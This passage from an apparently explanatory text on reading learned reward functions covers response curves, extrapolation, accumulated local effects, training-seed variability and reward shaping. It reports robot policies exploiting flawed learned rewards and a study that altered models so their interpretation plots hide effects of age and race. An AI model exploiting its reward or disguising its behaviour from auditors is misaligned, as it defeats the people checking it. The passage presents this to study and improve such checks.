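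One of these failures shows the benefit of a readable reward. A simulated car was supposed to drive to a goal, but it sometimes stayed near its starting height on the map instead. The tree's first two splits sensibly rewarded being close to the goal, but others penalised leaving a narrow horizontal corridor and rewarded facing away from the goal. Bewley and Lecue traced the corridor to the training clips. The car always started facing right, so most of the successful clips showed it driving straight ahead, and the tree rewarded staying in the corridor as well as being close to the goal. Someone inspecting a neural network's reward would have had to choose the right slice to see this.

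In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) measured how much performance readable trees lose compared with neural networks on three simulated jet-flying tasks: following another jet in a straight line, chasing one that moves erratically, and approaching a runway. They did ten runs for each combination of task and model, and in each run a program with a known reward made 1,000 choices. The table gives the median loss in performance. Zero means the agent did as well as one trained on the known reward, and 1 means it did no better than random flying.

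| Task | Neural network | Tree, new splitting rule | Tree, 2022 splitting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The new rule picks the split that leaves the fewest wrongly predicted choices. With it, the trees lost between 4% and 12% of the difference between good and random flying, while the networks lost almost nothing. The trees had about 20 leaves, which a person can read in a few minutes. They did worst on the Follow task, where the known reward is a simple weighted sum. This isn't surprising, because a tree can only approximate a steady slope with steps. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks as the true reward becomes more complex, but three tasks are too few to establish this.

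On the Follow and Land tasks, the new trees predicted the choices more accurately than the networks did, yet the agents trained on them flew worse, so a reward that predicts choices more accurately doesn't always produce better behaviour. The difference in performance might change with real pilots, because a program made all the choices. In a separate test with deliberate errors added to the program's choices, performance didn't drop much until about 20% of them were wrong.

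More recent work keeps the neural network but adds readable parts. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that first predicts concepts people can understand and then computes the reward from them. The paper reports no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences between texts. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people who compare robot movements also mark their reasons, such as safety or smoothness, and the model learns to predict both the choice and the reasons.

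Readable concepts and reasons make it easier to see what a reward is about, but they don't show how it responds to a particular input. If a driving reward contained a learned "safety" score, we could see how much weight the reward gives that score. We would still have to plot the score to find out whether it falls when the car speeds up beside another car.

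## Slices through states the training data lacks

A learned feature has a value for every combination of inputs, including combinations that no training clip contained. The model extrapolates for those combinations, so its output depends on how the network happens to generalize from the states it was trained on. User 1's heading curve probably contains a lot of extrapolation, because it covers a full circle of headings with the car at 80% of top speed.

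### How much of the circle the clips covered

Katz and colleagues optimised every clip for non-negative weights on the hand-coded features, so turning away from 90° lowers the reward unless it improves another feature. A lane change can make up for this loss, but it needs only a moderate angle. A car facing sideways in the middle lane leaves the road after travelling 0.255, or one and a half lane widths.

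The anchor point further limits which clips can match the curve. The other car follows the same path in every clip, so its distance from the robot car depends only on the time and the robot car's position. For a clip to match the curve at 270°, the robot car must have turned around and, at that moment, be in the middle lane at 80% of top speed and 0.5 from the other car. Few queries are likely to contain anything close to this.

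The training clips did include some unusual states. The program looked for weight vectors that were far apart, so some clips may have come from vectors with almost no weight on heading. The search for the best trajectory could also get stuck on a poor one, although the researchers ran it from ten random starting points and kept the best result. The best trajectory under user 13's hand-coded reward starts by moving backward, because this driver chose so many backward clips. But if the car was reversing in those clips, they provide no data for a heading curve at speed 0.8. Counting the headings in the clips would show how much of the full circle they covered.

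### What the network does there

Only the heading θ varies along this curve, so each hidden unit computes ReLU(uθ + k). Here u is the unit's heading coefficient, and k combines its constant with the held inputs. At headings above all the corners, every unit with a positive u is on and every unit with a negative u is off. The value before the tanh is then a straight line:

slope = sum of a × u over all units with positive u

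where a is the unit's last-layer coefficient. The held position, distance and speed don't appear in this sum. They affect where the last bend is and how high the line is at that point, but the final slope is the same at every anchor. If it's positive, the feature drifts towards 1, and if it's negative, towards −1, whatever the driver wants. The tanh then makes the drift look like a plateau.

The curve can also bend beyond the edge of the data, and these bends may have nothing to do with the driver. A unit that is off in every training state has no effect on any predicted choice, so training doesn't change its parameters. A penalty on large parameters would change them, but Katz and colleagues describe none. If such a unit switches on at 120°, it bends the curve there, and the size of the bend depends on parameter values left from random initialization or early training.

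In an example with invented numbers, two networks agree at all headings up to 120°, where the value before the tanh is 0.5 and falling by 0.02 per degree. Network A has no bends past 120°, so its line keeps falling at that rate. Network B has one leftover unit that switches on at 120° and adds 0.025 per degree, so its line rises by 0.005 per degree from there.

| Heading | Feature in network A | Feature in network B |
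|---|---|---|
| 120° | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 180° | −0.60 | 0.66 |
| 270° | −0.99 | 0.85 |
| 360° | −1.00 | 0.94 |

The two networks predict the same choice for any pair of clips in which the heading stays below 120°. With a weight of 0.3, their rewards for a car facing backward differ by 0.55 per state.

User 1's curve has a narrow peak and a low plateau, like network A's. If the clips contained only headings near 90°, a network would produce this shape as long as its output was falling at both edges of the data and did not turn upward beyond them. The plateau is therefore poor evidence that user 1 dislikes facing sideways as much as facing backward.

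### When each value is ordinary but the combination isn't

A slice can pass through states the training data lacks even if every input stays within its usual range. If fast cars in the clips are usually far from the other car, high speeds and short distances rarely occur together, even if each is common. A speed curve with the distance held at 0.2 then ends in a region with almost no data.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied this problem in simulations where they knew each input's true effect. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. Five inputs had a coefficient of 1, and the others had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Hooker and Mentch fitted random forests (averages of many decision trees), neural networks with 20 hidden units, and linear models. They then shuffled one input's values among the cases and measured how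 much worse the predictions became. Like a response curve, this changes one input and leaves the others unchanged.

When all the inputs were independent, the three kinds of model ranked them correctly. The researchers then gave two of the inputs with coefficient 1 a correlation of 0.9. The forests and networks ranked these two above the other three inputs with the same coefficient, and often above the input with coefficient 1.2. The linear models still ranked everything correctly, because the true relationship was linear and their fit therefore stayed correct outside the data. In a variant of the simulation, more data removed the distortion when the correlation was weak, but at a correlation of 0.9 some remained even with 5,000 cases.

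In a simpler simulation, Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data sets of 200 points each. The outcome was x₁ plus noise, and a second input, x₂, had no effect but was strongly correlated with x₁. The points therefore lay along a diagonal band, which left two corners of the square empty. The networks' predictions varied much more in those corners than near the data. The individual response curves followed the true relationship reasonably well where there were data, but could be very different elsewhere. The forests made a more consistent mistake, giving x₂ an effect it didn't have.

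A low correlation doesn't rule out this problem. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, warn that the usual correlation coefficient detects only straight-line relationships. For example, if the other car is in the middle lane and level with the robot car, the distance d is 0 when the robot car is in the middle lane and 0.17 when it is in either outer lane. If the robot car is in each lane equally often, the correlation between x_r and d is zero, although x_r determines d completely. A scatter plot of the two inputs would show the dependence.

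### Marginal plots

Partial dependence has the same weakness as the response curves it averages. A marginal plot avoids it by never changing a recorded state. For speed, its value is

M(v) = average of f(xᵢ, dᵢ, θᵢ, vᵢ) over the recorded states whose speed vᵢ is close to v

The drawback is that the curve also reflects everything else that differs between slow and fast states. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) compares this to leaving a relevant variable out of a regression. The curve for one input also includes the effects of inputs correlated with it.

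A marginal plot can slope even when the model doesn't use the input. Suppose a learned feature depended only on distance from the other car. If fast cars tend to be farther away, the marginal plot for speed would rise, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the feature reflects a preference for speed rather than distance.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley proposed a method that stays near the recorded states without mixing the inputs' effects in this way. It adds up the effects of many small changes:

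1. Divide the range of speeds into intervals that contain about equally many recorded states.
2. For each state in an interval, compute the feature with the speed set to the interval's upper end and again with it set to the lower end. Leave the other inputs as recorded, and subtract the second value from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest speed to the highest.
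5. Shift the whole curve so that its average over the data is zero.

The subtraction in step 2 removes whatever the other inputs contribute on their own. Suppose the feature is 0.2v + 0.6d, and the recorded distance increases with speed. The table shows how much each plot rises from its value at speed 0.4.

| Speed | Distance in the recorded states | Rise in marginal plot | Rise in accumulated local effects |
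|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.12 |

Raising the speed from 0.4 to 1.0 at a fixed distance adds 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the last column is right and the marginal plot shows four times the true effect.

Apley tested the method on networks with ten hidden units. The outcome was x₁ + x₂² plus noise, and the two inputs were again strongly correlated. Over 50 repetitions, the accumulated local effects were always close to the true curves, while partial dependence was often too inaccurate to be useful. The networks explained about 97% of the variance in the outcome, almost as much as the noise allowed, so accurate predictions don't guarantee that a curve is reliable for inputs the training data lacks.

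Accumulated local effects can mislead when inputs interact. In the earlier example, the feature rises with speed in the left-hand lane and falls with speed in the right-hand lane. If slow cars in the clips keep to the right-hand lane and fast cars to the left, the accumulated curve falls by 0.29 over the slow intervals and rises by 0.29 over the fast ones. This makes a V with its lowest point at speed 0.7, although the feature isn't V-shaped in either lane. Apley gives a similar example, the product of two correlated inputs, and warns against interpreting single-input plots on their own when interactions are strong.

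The method also needs enough data in every part of the range. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, note that it evaluates the model only near recorded states, because each state moves by at most the width of its interval. But if the interval is wide, a state can still move far from the recorded data. Suppose nearly all recorded headings are between 60° and 120°, and a few are near 270°. One interval could then stretch from about 120° to 270°, and step 2 would turn cars that face roughly along the road so that they face backward. Equally wide intervals would avoid this, but some would contain no states and therefore have no average.

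The choice of plot depends on the question:

| Plot | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Response curve or partial dependence | How does the output change if only the speed changes? |
| Marginal plot | What is the average output in recorded states with this speed? |
| Accumulated local effects | What do small changes of speed add up to, each measured where that speed occurs? |

According to Molnar and colleagues, methods that change one input independently of the others are true to the model but not to the data. They say the reverse holds for marginal plots and similar methods.

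A curve that describes the model accurately can still mislead readers about the outcome. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses a model with two inputs. The first is informative but noisy, and the second contains only noise related to the noise in the first. The best model uses the second input to cancel noise in the first, so the partial dependence curve for the second input slopes even though that input has no statistical relationship with the outcome.

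### Manipulated plots

Someone who controls a model can also use the empty regions to deceive. In *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) changed models' outputs at inputs unlike the real data. This made the partial dependence plots look nearly flat while most predictions for real cases stayed the same. They hid the effect of age in a car insurance model, and of age and race in a model that predicts reoffending. The method also worked on simulated data with correlations of only 0.3 between inputs.

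One defence is to plot all the individual response curves. In an example from the reoffending model, the full set of curves exposed the manipulation, while curves for only the 10th and 90th percentiles were much less revealing.

### Why rewards are different

A model that predicts insurance claims gets its inputs from people who apply for insurance. A strange output for an 18-year-old with 40 years of driving experience does no harm, because no such person applies. It therefore makes sense to leave that region out of the plot, and the alternatives to partial dependence do roughly that.

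An agent's own actions determine which inputs its reward function receives. If the reward is high for a car that spins in the middle lane, an agent that searches for high reward may learn to spin there. Leaving those states out of the plot would then hide an important flaw in the reward. Molnar and colleagues similarly write that, for models in general, extrapolation can be the right choice if the question is how a model behaves outside the data.

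We therefore need to separate states that are merely missing from the clips from states that can't occur at all.

| State of the robot car | In the clips? | Can it occur? |
|---|---|---|
| Middle lane, facing straight ahead at speed 0.8 | Probably often | Yes |
| Middle lane, facing backward at speed 0.8 | Rarely or never | Yes |
| Centre of the left-hand lane, 0.1 from the other car | Never | Not while the other car keeps to its path |

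The state in the last row is impossible only because of how the researchers scripted the other car. If a real driver could move that car into the left-hand lane, the state would become possible and the network's output there would matter.

### Accurate rewards that led to bad behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured what can happen when an agent optimises a learned reward. They used three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

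The researchers treated the simulators' built-in reward for each task as the true reward. They trained an expert on it and recorded 324 trajectories, replacing between none and all of the expert's actions with random ones. A program then labelled all 52,326 possible pairs of trajectories according to the true reward. This is far more data than the 70 answers per driver in the driving study, and the labels contain no human error.

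For each task, the researchers fitted a neural network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units to these choices and tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. They then used the learned reward to train a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error over a million time steps. They trained another policy the same way with the true reward. The policy results below are averages over three training runs.

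| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward's accuracy on test pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success rate, policy trained on true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Learned reward earned by the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward earned by the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

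The last two rows show that the fault was in the learned reward, not in the training by trial and error. If that training had failed, the first policy would have earned little of the learned reward, but it earned more than the successful policy on every task.

More data raised the success rate in the feeding task from 6% with 780 choices to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326, but in the scratching task the rate never rose above about 1%. Higher accuracy didn't reliably lead to better behaviour. In experiments with noisy choices, some rewards that predicted 99.5% of the validation choices led to worse behaviour than others that predicted 98.5%.

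The problem was how the learned rewards behaved outside the training data. In one comparison, the researchers measured the distance between each of two learned rewards and the true reward. On the training states, the larger network's reward was slightly closer to the true reward than the smaller network's (0.210 against 0.233). On the states that the optimised policies visited, both were much farther away, and the larger network's reward was the farther of the two (0.707 against 0.598).

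This failure did not occur on another task, in which a simulated animal has to run. There, the reward learned from 52,326 choices correctly gave the expert a higher score than the policy trained on that reward. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

### A reward that rises behind the head

The feeding task shows what a response curve could have revealed. The true reward includes a term equal to minus the distance between the spoon and the mouth. One of the network's inputs is the signed difference between their positions along one axis. This difference is negative when the spoon is in front of the face, zero when the spoon is level with the mouth, and positive when the spoon is behind the head.

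Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. On that side, moving the spoon closer also increases the signed difference, so either rule predicts the choices well. The network learned to reward a larger signed difference. Tien and colleagues found this by computing the slope of the reward with respect to each input along a trajectory of the trained policy. The slope for this input was positive and nearly constant, but it should have turned negative behind the head. The robot therefore gained reward by moving the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

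The paper doesn't show a response curve, but the slopes suggest what one would look like. The table uses invented values, with the other two position differences at zero and the learned slope set to 1.

| Signed difference | True distance term | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The learned curve is exactly right in front of the face, but it keeps rising behind the head, where anyone who knows the task can see that it shouldn't. Cutting the curve off where the data became scarce would have removed the only visible sign of the error, and a plotting default that stops at the 95th percentile of the data could do the same.

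The reaching task failed in a way that is harder to see on a curve. The arm folded up and spun very fast. The true reward doesn't depend on joint speed, but the learned reward rose slightly with it because fast states happened to have slightly higher rewards in the training data. A curve drawn only over the training speeds might look almost flat. But if the reward rises by 0.01 per unit of speed, going from 0 to 5 adds 0.05, while going from 0 to 200 adds 2. Extending the curve to the highest speed the arm can reach would show this larger increase.

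The driving reward limits such errors better than these rewards do. Tien and colleagues describe no tanh at the network's output, and without one the reward can keep rising linearly past the last bend. The learned driving feature stays between −1 and 1, and the reward also includes hand-coded features. If a car turns from facing straight ahead (90°) to facing backward (270°), the weighted sine of its heading falls by 2 × w_heading, while the learned feature can add at most 2 × w_learned. If both weights are positive and w_heading is larger, facing straight ahead therefore always has a higher reward than facing backward at the same position, distance and speed. When the car turns sideways, the sine falls by only 1, so w_heading must be more than twice w_learned to guarantee that facing straight ahead has the higher reward.

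Tien and colleagues tried to keep the agent near the training data by penalising it for moving away. They measured the distance with a second network trained to recognise unfamiliar states. Performance got worse, because the penalty gave the agent another number to exploit.

### How to plot and read the two parts

A useful plot covers everything the agent can reach and marks which part has data behind it:

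1. Set the range to all reachable values. For the car, that means headings from 0° to 360° and speeds from −1 to 1. An even grid works well, although Molnar and colleagues recommend values taken from the data for ordinary models, to avoid extrapolation.
2. Leave out combinations that can't occur, such as a distance of 0.1 in the centre of the left-hand lane.
3. Find the recorded states that are close to the anchor in the held inputs, as in the earlier overlay of observations, and note their values of the varying input. Count clips rather than states.
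4. Draw the curve as a solid line where several clips have states, and as a dotted line elsewhere.
5. Draw a second curve for the total weighted reward, with the same solid and dotted parts.

Step 3 matters because the overall range of an input can be much wider than its range near the anchor. Hooker and Mentch drew some of their curves this way, with a solid line only where the varying input was plausible given the others. They could calculate that range because they had generated the data themselves. With real data we have to estimate it, so the boundary between solid and dotted lines is approximate.

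The solid part of the curve is evidence about the driver, because changing it would change the predicted answers. The dotted part shows only the reward an agent would receive in those states, and its shape may come from nothing more than a leftover hidden unit. If the dotted part of the total reward rises above the highest solid point, the agent may have a reason to enter those states. The driver should then compare clips from that region with clips of ordinary driving.

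Suppose user 1's clips contain headings from 60° to 120° near the anchor. The feature curve is then solid at its peak and dotted along its plateau. The plateau shows that the learned feature gives the car no reason to turn sideways or backward, but it doesn't show which of those headings user 1 would mind more.

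## Telling a person's preference from an accident of training

For some drivers, the learned feature is higher when the car veers right than when it drives straight. Before calling this a preference, we need to know whether the rise would return if the network were trained again. Katz and colleagues trained each driver's network 40 times on the same 70 answers and kept the five networks that best predicted the driver's other 30 answers. The runs differ only in their random numbers, such as the network's starting parameters. If the rise appears in only one or two of the five networks, it probably comes from those numbers rather than from the driver.

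### Seventy answers and 601 parameters

The network has 601 parameters: four input coefficients, a constant and a last-layer coefficient for each of its 100 hidden units, plus one constant in the last layer. But each answer provides at most one bit of information, as Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*.

The network's predictions for the 70 questions depend only on 70 numbers, the difference in reward between the two clips in each question. Keeping these numbers fixed puts 70 conditions on 601 parameters, so near any fitted network the parameters can move slightly in at least 531 independent directions with almost no effect on the predictions. In 100 of these directions the feature stays the same, because doubling a unit's input coefficients and constant while halving its last-layer coefficient changes nothing.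 Moving in the remaining 431 or more can change the curve.

This can happen even at headings that the clips cover well, because each answer is a comparison of totals over whole clips. If a car swerves right and then left by the same amount, it spends as much time at 80° as at 100°. Raising the feature by 0.1 at 80° and lowering it by 0.1 at 100° leaves that clip's total unchanged but tilts the curve to the right.

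The function a training run learns depends partly on where the run started. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) notes that runs with different random seeds generally converge to different functions, and it compares the networks' outputs because summaries of their decisions can miss these differences. *Performance is not enough* (2023) gives an example in which four kinds of model, including a neural network, each explain 72.9% of the variance in the outcome, but their partial dependence curves differ clearly for two of the three inputs.

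### How much luck is in the accuracies

If a model's true accuracy is p and we test it on n questions, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 7.3 percentage points for the 30 validation questions and 4.6 points for the 75 test questions. A network whose true accuracy is 80% will average 24 right answers out of 30, but it will often get 22 or 26.

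Choosing five of 40 networks by their accuracy on only 30 validation questions favors networks that scored well by luck. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns of this bias in research on game-playing agents, where researchers often train several with different seeds and then select which to report. Suppose all 40 networks had a true accuracy of 80% and made their mistakes independently. The best five would still average about 91% on the validation questions. The real effect is smaller, because the networks answer the same questions and share many of their mistakes. But some of the 35 discarded networks may be just as good as the five the researchers kept, and their curves may look different.

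The test accuracies don't have this bias, because the 75 test questions weren't used in the choice. Katz and colleagues report the mean accuracy of the five networks for each driver, with error bars for the standard deviation among the five. These bars show how much the retained runs differ, but they don't include the 4.6 points of uncertainty that come from having only 75 questions.

It would also be wrong to apply the 4.6 points directly to the gains over the hand-coded reward. Both rewards answer the same questions, so the questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the gain. If only the new reward is right on b questions and only the old one on c, then

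gain = (b − c)/n, standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

The table shows two ways to get a gain near 2%, the smallest reported, and two ways to get a gain near 21%, the largest.

| Only new reward right | Only old reward right | Gain (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 11 | 9 | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| 16 | 0 | 21.3 | 4.7 |
| 28 | 12 | 21.3 | 8.1 |

Katz and colleagues report accuracies but not these counts, so the exact errors are unknown. The smallest gain could easily be due to chance in either case, since even in the first row, two equally good rewards would split the two questions this way a quarter of the time. The largest gain is more than 2.5 standard errors in both of its rows. The evidence for the group is stronger than for most individuals. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least 14 of 15 drivers would show a gain in only about one in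 2,000 studies.

### One network or an average?

Katz and colleagues don't state whether their curves and maps show one network or an average of the five. The caption of user 1's heading curve suggests one, since it describes the line as "the output of the neural network". The instructions for their code also load a single saved network to draw user 1's plots. If the published plots show one network, readers still don't know which of the five it is.

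Suppose five training runs produce networks whose response curves have narrow peaks at 80°, 85°, 90°, 95° and 100°. The average of these curves has a broad hump instead of a sharp peak. A sharp peak in an average would therefore show that the runs' peaks are in about the same position, whereas a sharp peak in one network provides no information about the others.

To test whether a bump is an accident of training, we have to rerun the code with a different random seed. The example in the instructions sets the seed to 24, so a second run uses the same random numbers as the first. A bump that returns under the same seed shows only that the computation is repeatable.

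### Overlaying the runs

The simplest remedy is to draw the curves from all five networks on one plot, after multiplying each by its weight and subtracting its value at a common point, such as 90°.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured how much of the disagreement between runs is only a difference in level. They trained ten reward models for text on the same data with the same settings. The models scored pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, on a scale from 1 to 20. The table gives the median variance among the ten models.

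| Test set | Score of preferred response | Preferred minus rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

If the errors in the two scores were unrelated, the variances in the second column would be about twice those in the first. They are much smaller, so most of the disagreement between models raises or lowers both scores together. On the reasoning questions, this accounts for almost all of the disagreement. On the chat questions, the gap between the preferred response's score and the other response's score still varies across models, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points.

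For the drivers, it is useful to compare the spread within one driver's runs with the spread between drivers. Each invented value below is the weighted learned feature at 60° minus its value at 90°. A positive value means the feature favours veering right.

| Driver | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| B | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
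| C | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

A and C differ by 0.12, while neither driver's runs vary by more than 0.04, so this difference doesn't come from the random seeds. B's runs differ even in direction. If a paper showed only run 4 for each driver, B would appear to like veering right more than A does. The hand-coded weights also change during training, so it's worth making the same table for the total reward, where some of the differences between B's runs might disappear.

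*Why2Speak* (2026) contains a real case like B's. It compares how strongly a model's behaviour depends on its reasoning under two training objectives, with three runs of each. The averages differ by about 0.06, but the three runs for one objective range from −0.07 to 0.11. Someone who had trained only one model with each objective could have reported a large difference, or one in the opposite direction.

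With all 15 drivers, we can estimate how much of the variation is personal. If the true differences between drivers have variance B² and runs for the same driver have variance W², the variance of the drivers' five-run means is about B² + W²/5. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.05 for the means and 0.10 for runs for the same driver, B² is about 0.0025 − 0.0020 = 0.0005, so B is about 0.02. A plot with one network per driver would then show a standard deviation of about 0.10, and nearly all of that variation would come from training.

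### Bands around an average

A common way to summarise several curves is to draw their average with a band around it. In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) did this for partial dependence curves on 35 datasets. For each dataset, they trained up to about 20 models and kept those whose error was within 5% of the best model's. To get the band, they repeatedly resampled the kept models and recomputed the average curve. In 15 of the 29 datasets with more than one kept model, the band contained less than 70% of the best model's curve.

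This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it sounds, because the band shows uncertainty about the average and narrows as the number of models grows. If 13 curves are normally distributed around their average, such a band contains a typical curve only about 41% of the time. In the two datasets with 13 models, the bands contained 42% and 64% of the best curve. With five networks, drawing all five curves is clearer than drawing a band.

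Five lines from the same 70 answers also can't show what would happen if the driver had answered differently. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) distinguishes the curve of one fixed model from the curve we would expect over many refits. We can include variation in the answers by drawing 70 questions at random from the training set, with repeats allowed, and retraining on those. Each sample contains about 44 different questions.

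The drivers also saw different questions, because the program chose each question based on the driver's earlier answers. To estimate how much this matters, we could give 15 simulated drivers the same reward, let each answer 100 active queries with realistic errors, and train their networks in the usual way. Any differences between their curves could not come from taste, so we would call a difference between real drivers personal only if it were larger.

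### Maps with a mean and a variance

Some newer methods estimate the uncertainty while they learn the reward. *MAVRL* maps rewards on a 10-by-10 grid and gives each square a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. Before any feedback, every square has mean 0 and variance 1. Training then balances fitting the feedback against staying close to that starting distribution.

On the maps, colour shows the mean and the size of each square is |1 − variance|. A large square means that uncertainty is fairly low, and a tiny one means that the feedback hardly reduced it. The formula is flawed because variances of 0.6 and 1.4 give the same size. The paper's separate maps of the mean and variance avoid this problem.

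The maps show that different kinds of feedback inform the model about different places. With two demonstrations, the model's uncertainty was fairly low along the demonstrated paths but high across much of the grid. The 256 pairwise comparisons covered more of the grid, but they could also produce a high reward for squares that the agent often crossed, even if those squares weren't the best places to be. The grid had more than two comparisons per square, while the driving feature has 70 comparisons for a four-dimensional space.

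The variance of each square's reward doesn't show how uncertain the difference between two squares is. *MAVRL* draws each square's error independently, so if two squares each have a standard deviation of 0.2, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.28. But if the real uncertainty is about the overall level of reward, both squares have the same error and the difference is known exactly. Over a ten-step clip, the total has a standard deviation of 0.63 if the errors are independent and 2 if they are shared.

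The variances also depend on how careful the model assumes people are. *MAVRL* generated all its feedback with programs, so it could test the effect of a wrong assumption. It scored agents on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is close to the best possible. On one grid, when the preference answers were almost random but the model treated them as fairly reliable, the score of agents trained from preferences alone fell from 80 to 20. With three other kinds of feedback added, the score fell only from 100 to 90. The driving study has no other feedback to compensate for a wrong assumption.

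### Drawing many networks from one fit

Zhou and Biyik's method is closer to the driving study, because it learns a neural reward from one person's choices between clips. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on a few answers and record how its parameters move.
2. Find the 200 main directions of that movement. The networks in the paper have more than 4,000 parameters, so this leaves a much smaller space.
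3. Put a normal distribution over positions in that space and update it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking something through noisy measurements.
4. Draw as many networks as needed from the distribution.

For the driving feature, we could draw 100 networks and plot 100 heading curves without training 100 times. Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 answers each, mostly generated by a program. The method predicted new choices as well as or better than four other methods, including an ensemble of five separately trained networks. On one walking task, they also measured how closely each method's probabilities matched how often its predictions were right, and theirs had the lowest calibration error.

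The width of the resulting band depends on noise levels that the researchers set in advance, and Zhou and Biyik found that performance was sensitive to all of them. The filter also narrows the distribution by the same amount whether an answer agrees with the prediction or contradicts it, so a surprising answer doesn't immediately widen the driver's band.

The distribution has a single peak around one trained network, so it can miss quite different networks that training from another starting point would have produced. It may also be too narrow where the clips have no data. Directions taken from how the weights moved during training may hardly vary the leftover hidden units that are off in every training state, so all 100 curves could share the same accidental bend. Zhou and Biyik also tried random directions, which would vary those units. These worked as well or better once the space was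 large enough.

A band of this kind doesn't account for a missing input. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) treats agreement among near-best models as strong evidence that an effect is a stable feature of the real world. But a hundred driving networks with only the distance input would all predict the same reward for user 1 whether the car was ahead or behind at a given distance. The band around the difference between front and back would have zero width, even though user 1's five-input map showed a preference for the front.

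## From the shape of a curve to what an agent would do

Even a curve that every training run reproduces shows the reward at only a single moment. An agent picks actions for their effect on the total reward, and it can visit only the states that its earlier actions lead to, so it does not always go to the highest point of the curve.

### Rewards add up over time

Suppose a car has five time steps left and earns a reward of 0.6 per step in its current state. In another state it would earn 0.9 per step, but it would take two steps to get there and earn nothing on the way.

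| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Move to the peak | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The car does better by staying at the lower value. With six steps left, both plans total 3.6, and with seven, going to the peak totals 4.5 and staying totals 4.2. The reward curve is the same in all three cases, so nobody could predict the car's choice from the curve alone.

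Many agents have no fixed end to plan for. They usually maximise a discounted total, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods for inferring preferences from behaviour. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now, where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. Staying is then worth 0.6/(1 − γ) and moving is worth 0.9γ²/(1 − γ), so moving is better only if γ is above about 0.82.

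The robot car's dynamics also limit how long it can stay at a peak. User 1's heat map is brightest beside the red car, but the robot car's speed is 1 everywhere on that map. If the red car is slower, a robot car at speed 1 passes through the bright region. To stay there it would have to slow down, and the feature may have different values at the lower speed.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, found a clear gap between reward and behaviour. They fitted rewards and policies to the recorded choices of 52 people who guided a simulated pedestrian across a road. They sorted the states into ten groups by whether the pedestrian was on the road and how close the nearest car was. In all ten groups, the fitted reward for a single step was higher on average for walking forward than for doing nothing, so someone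 who looked only at that reward would predict a pedestrian who keeps walking. But the trained policy did nothing more often than it walked forward in four of the groups, and the people did so in six, presumably because waiting gives up a little reward now to avoid a collision later.

### Different curves, same best policy

Two rewards can look completely different and still lead to the same behaviour. One way to produce such a pair is potential shaping. We choose any function ψ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

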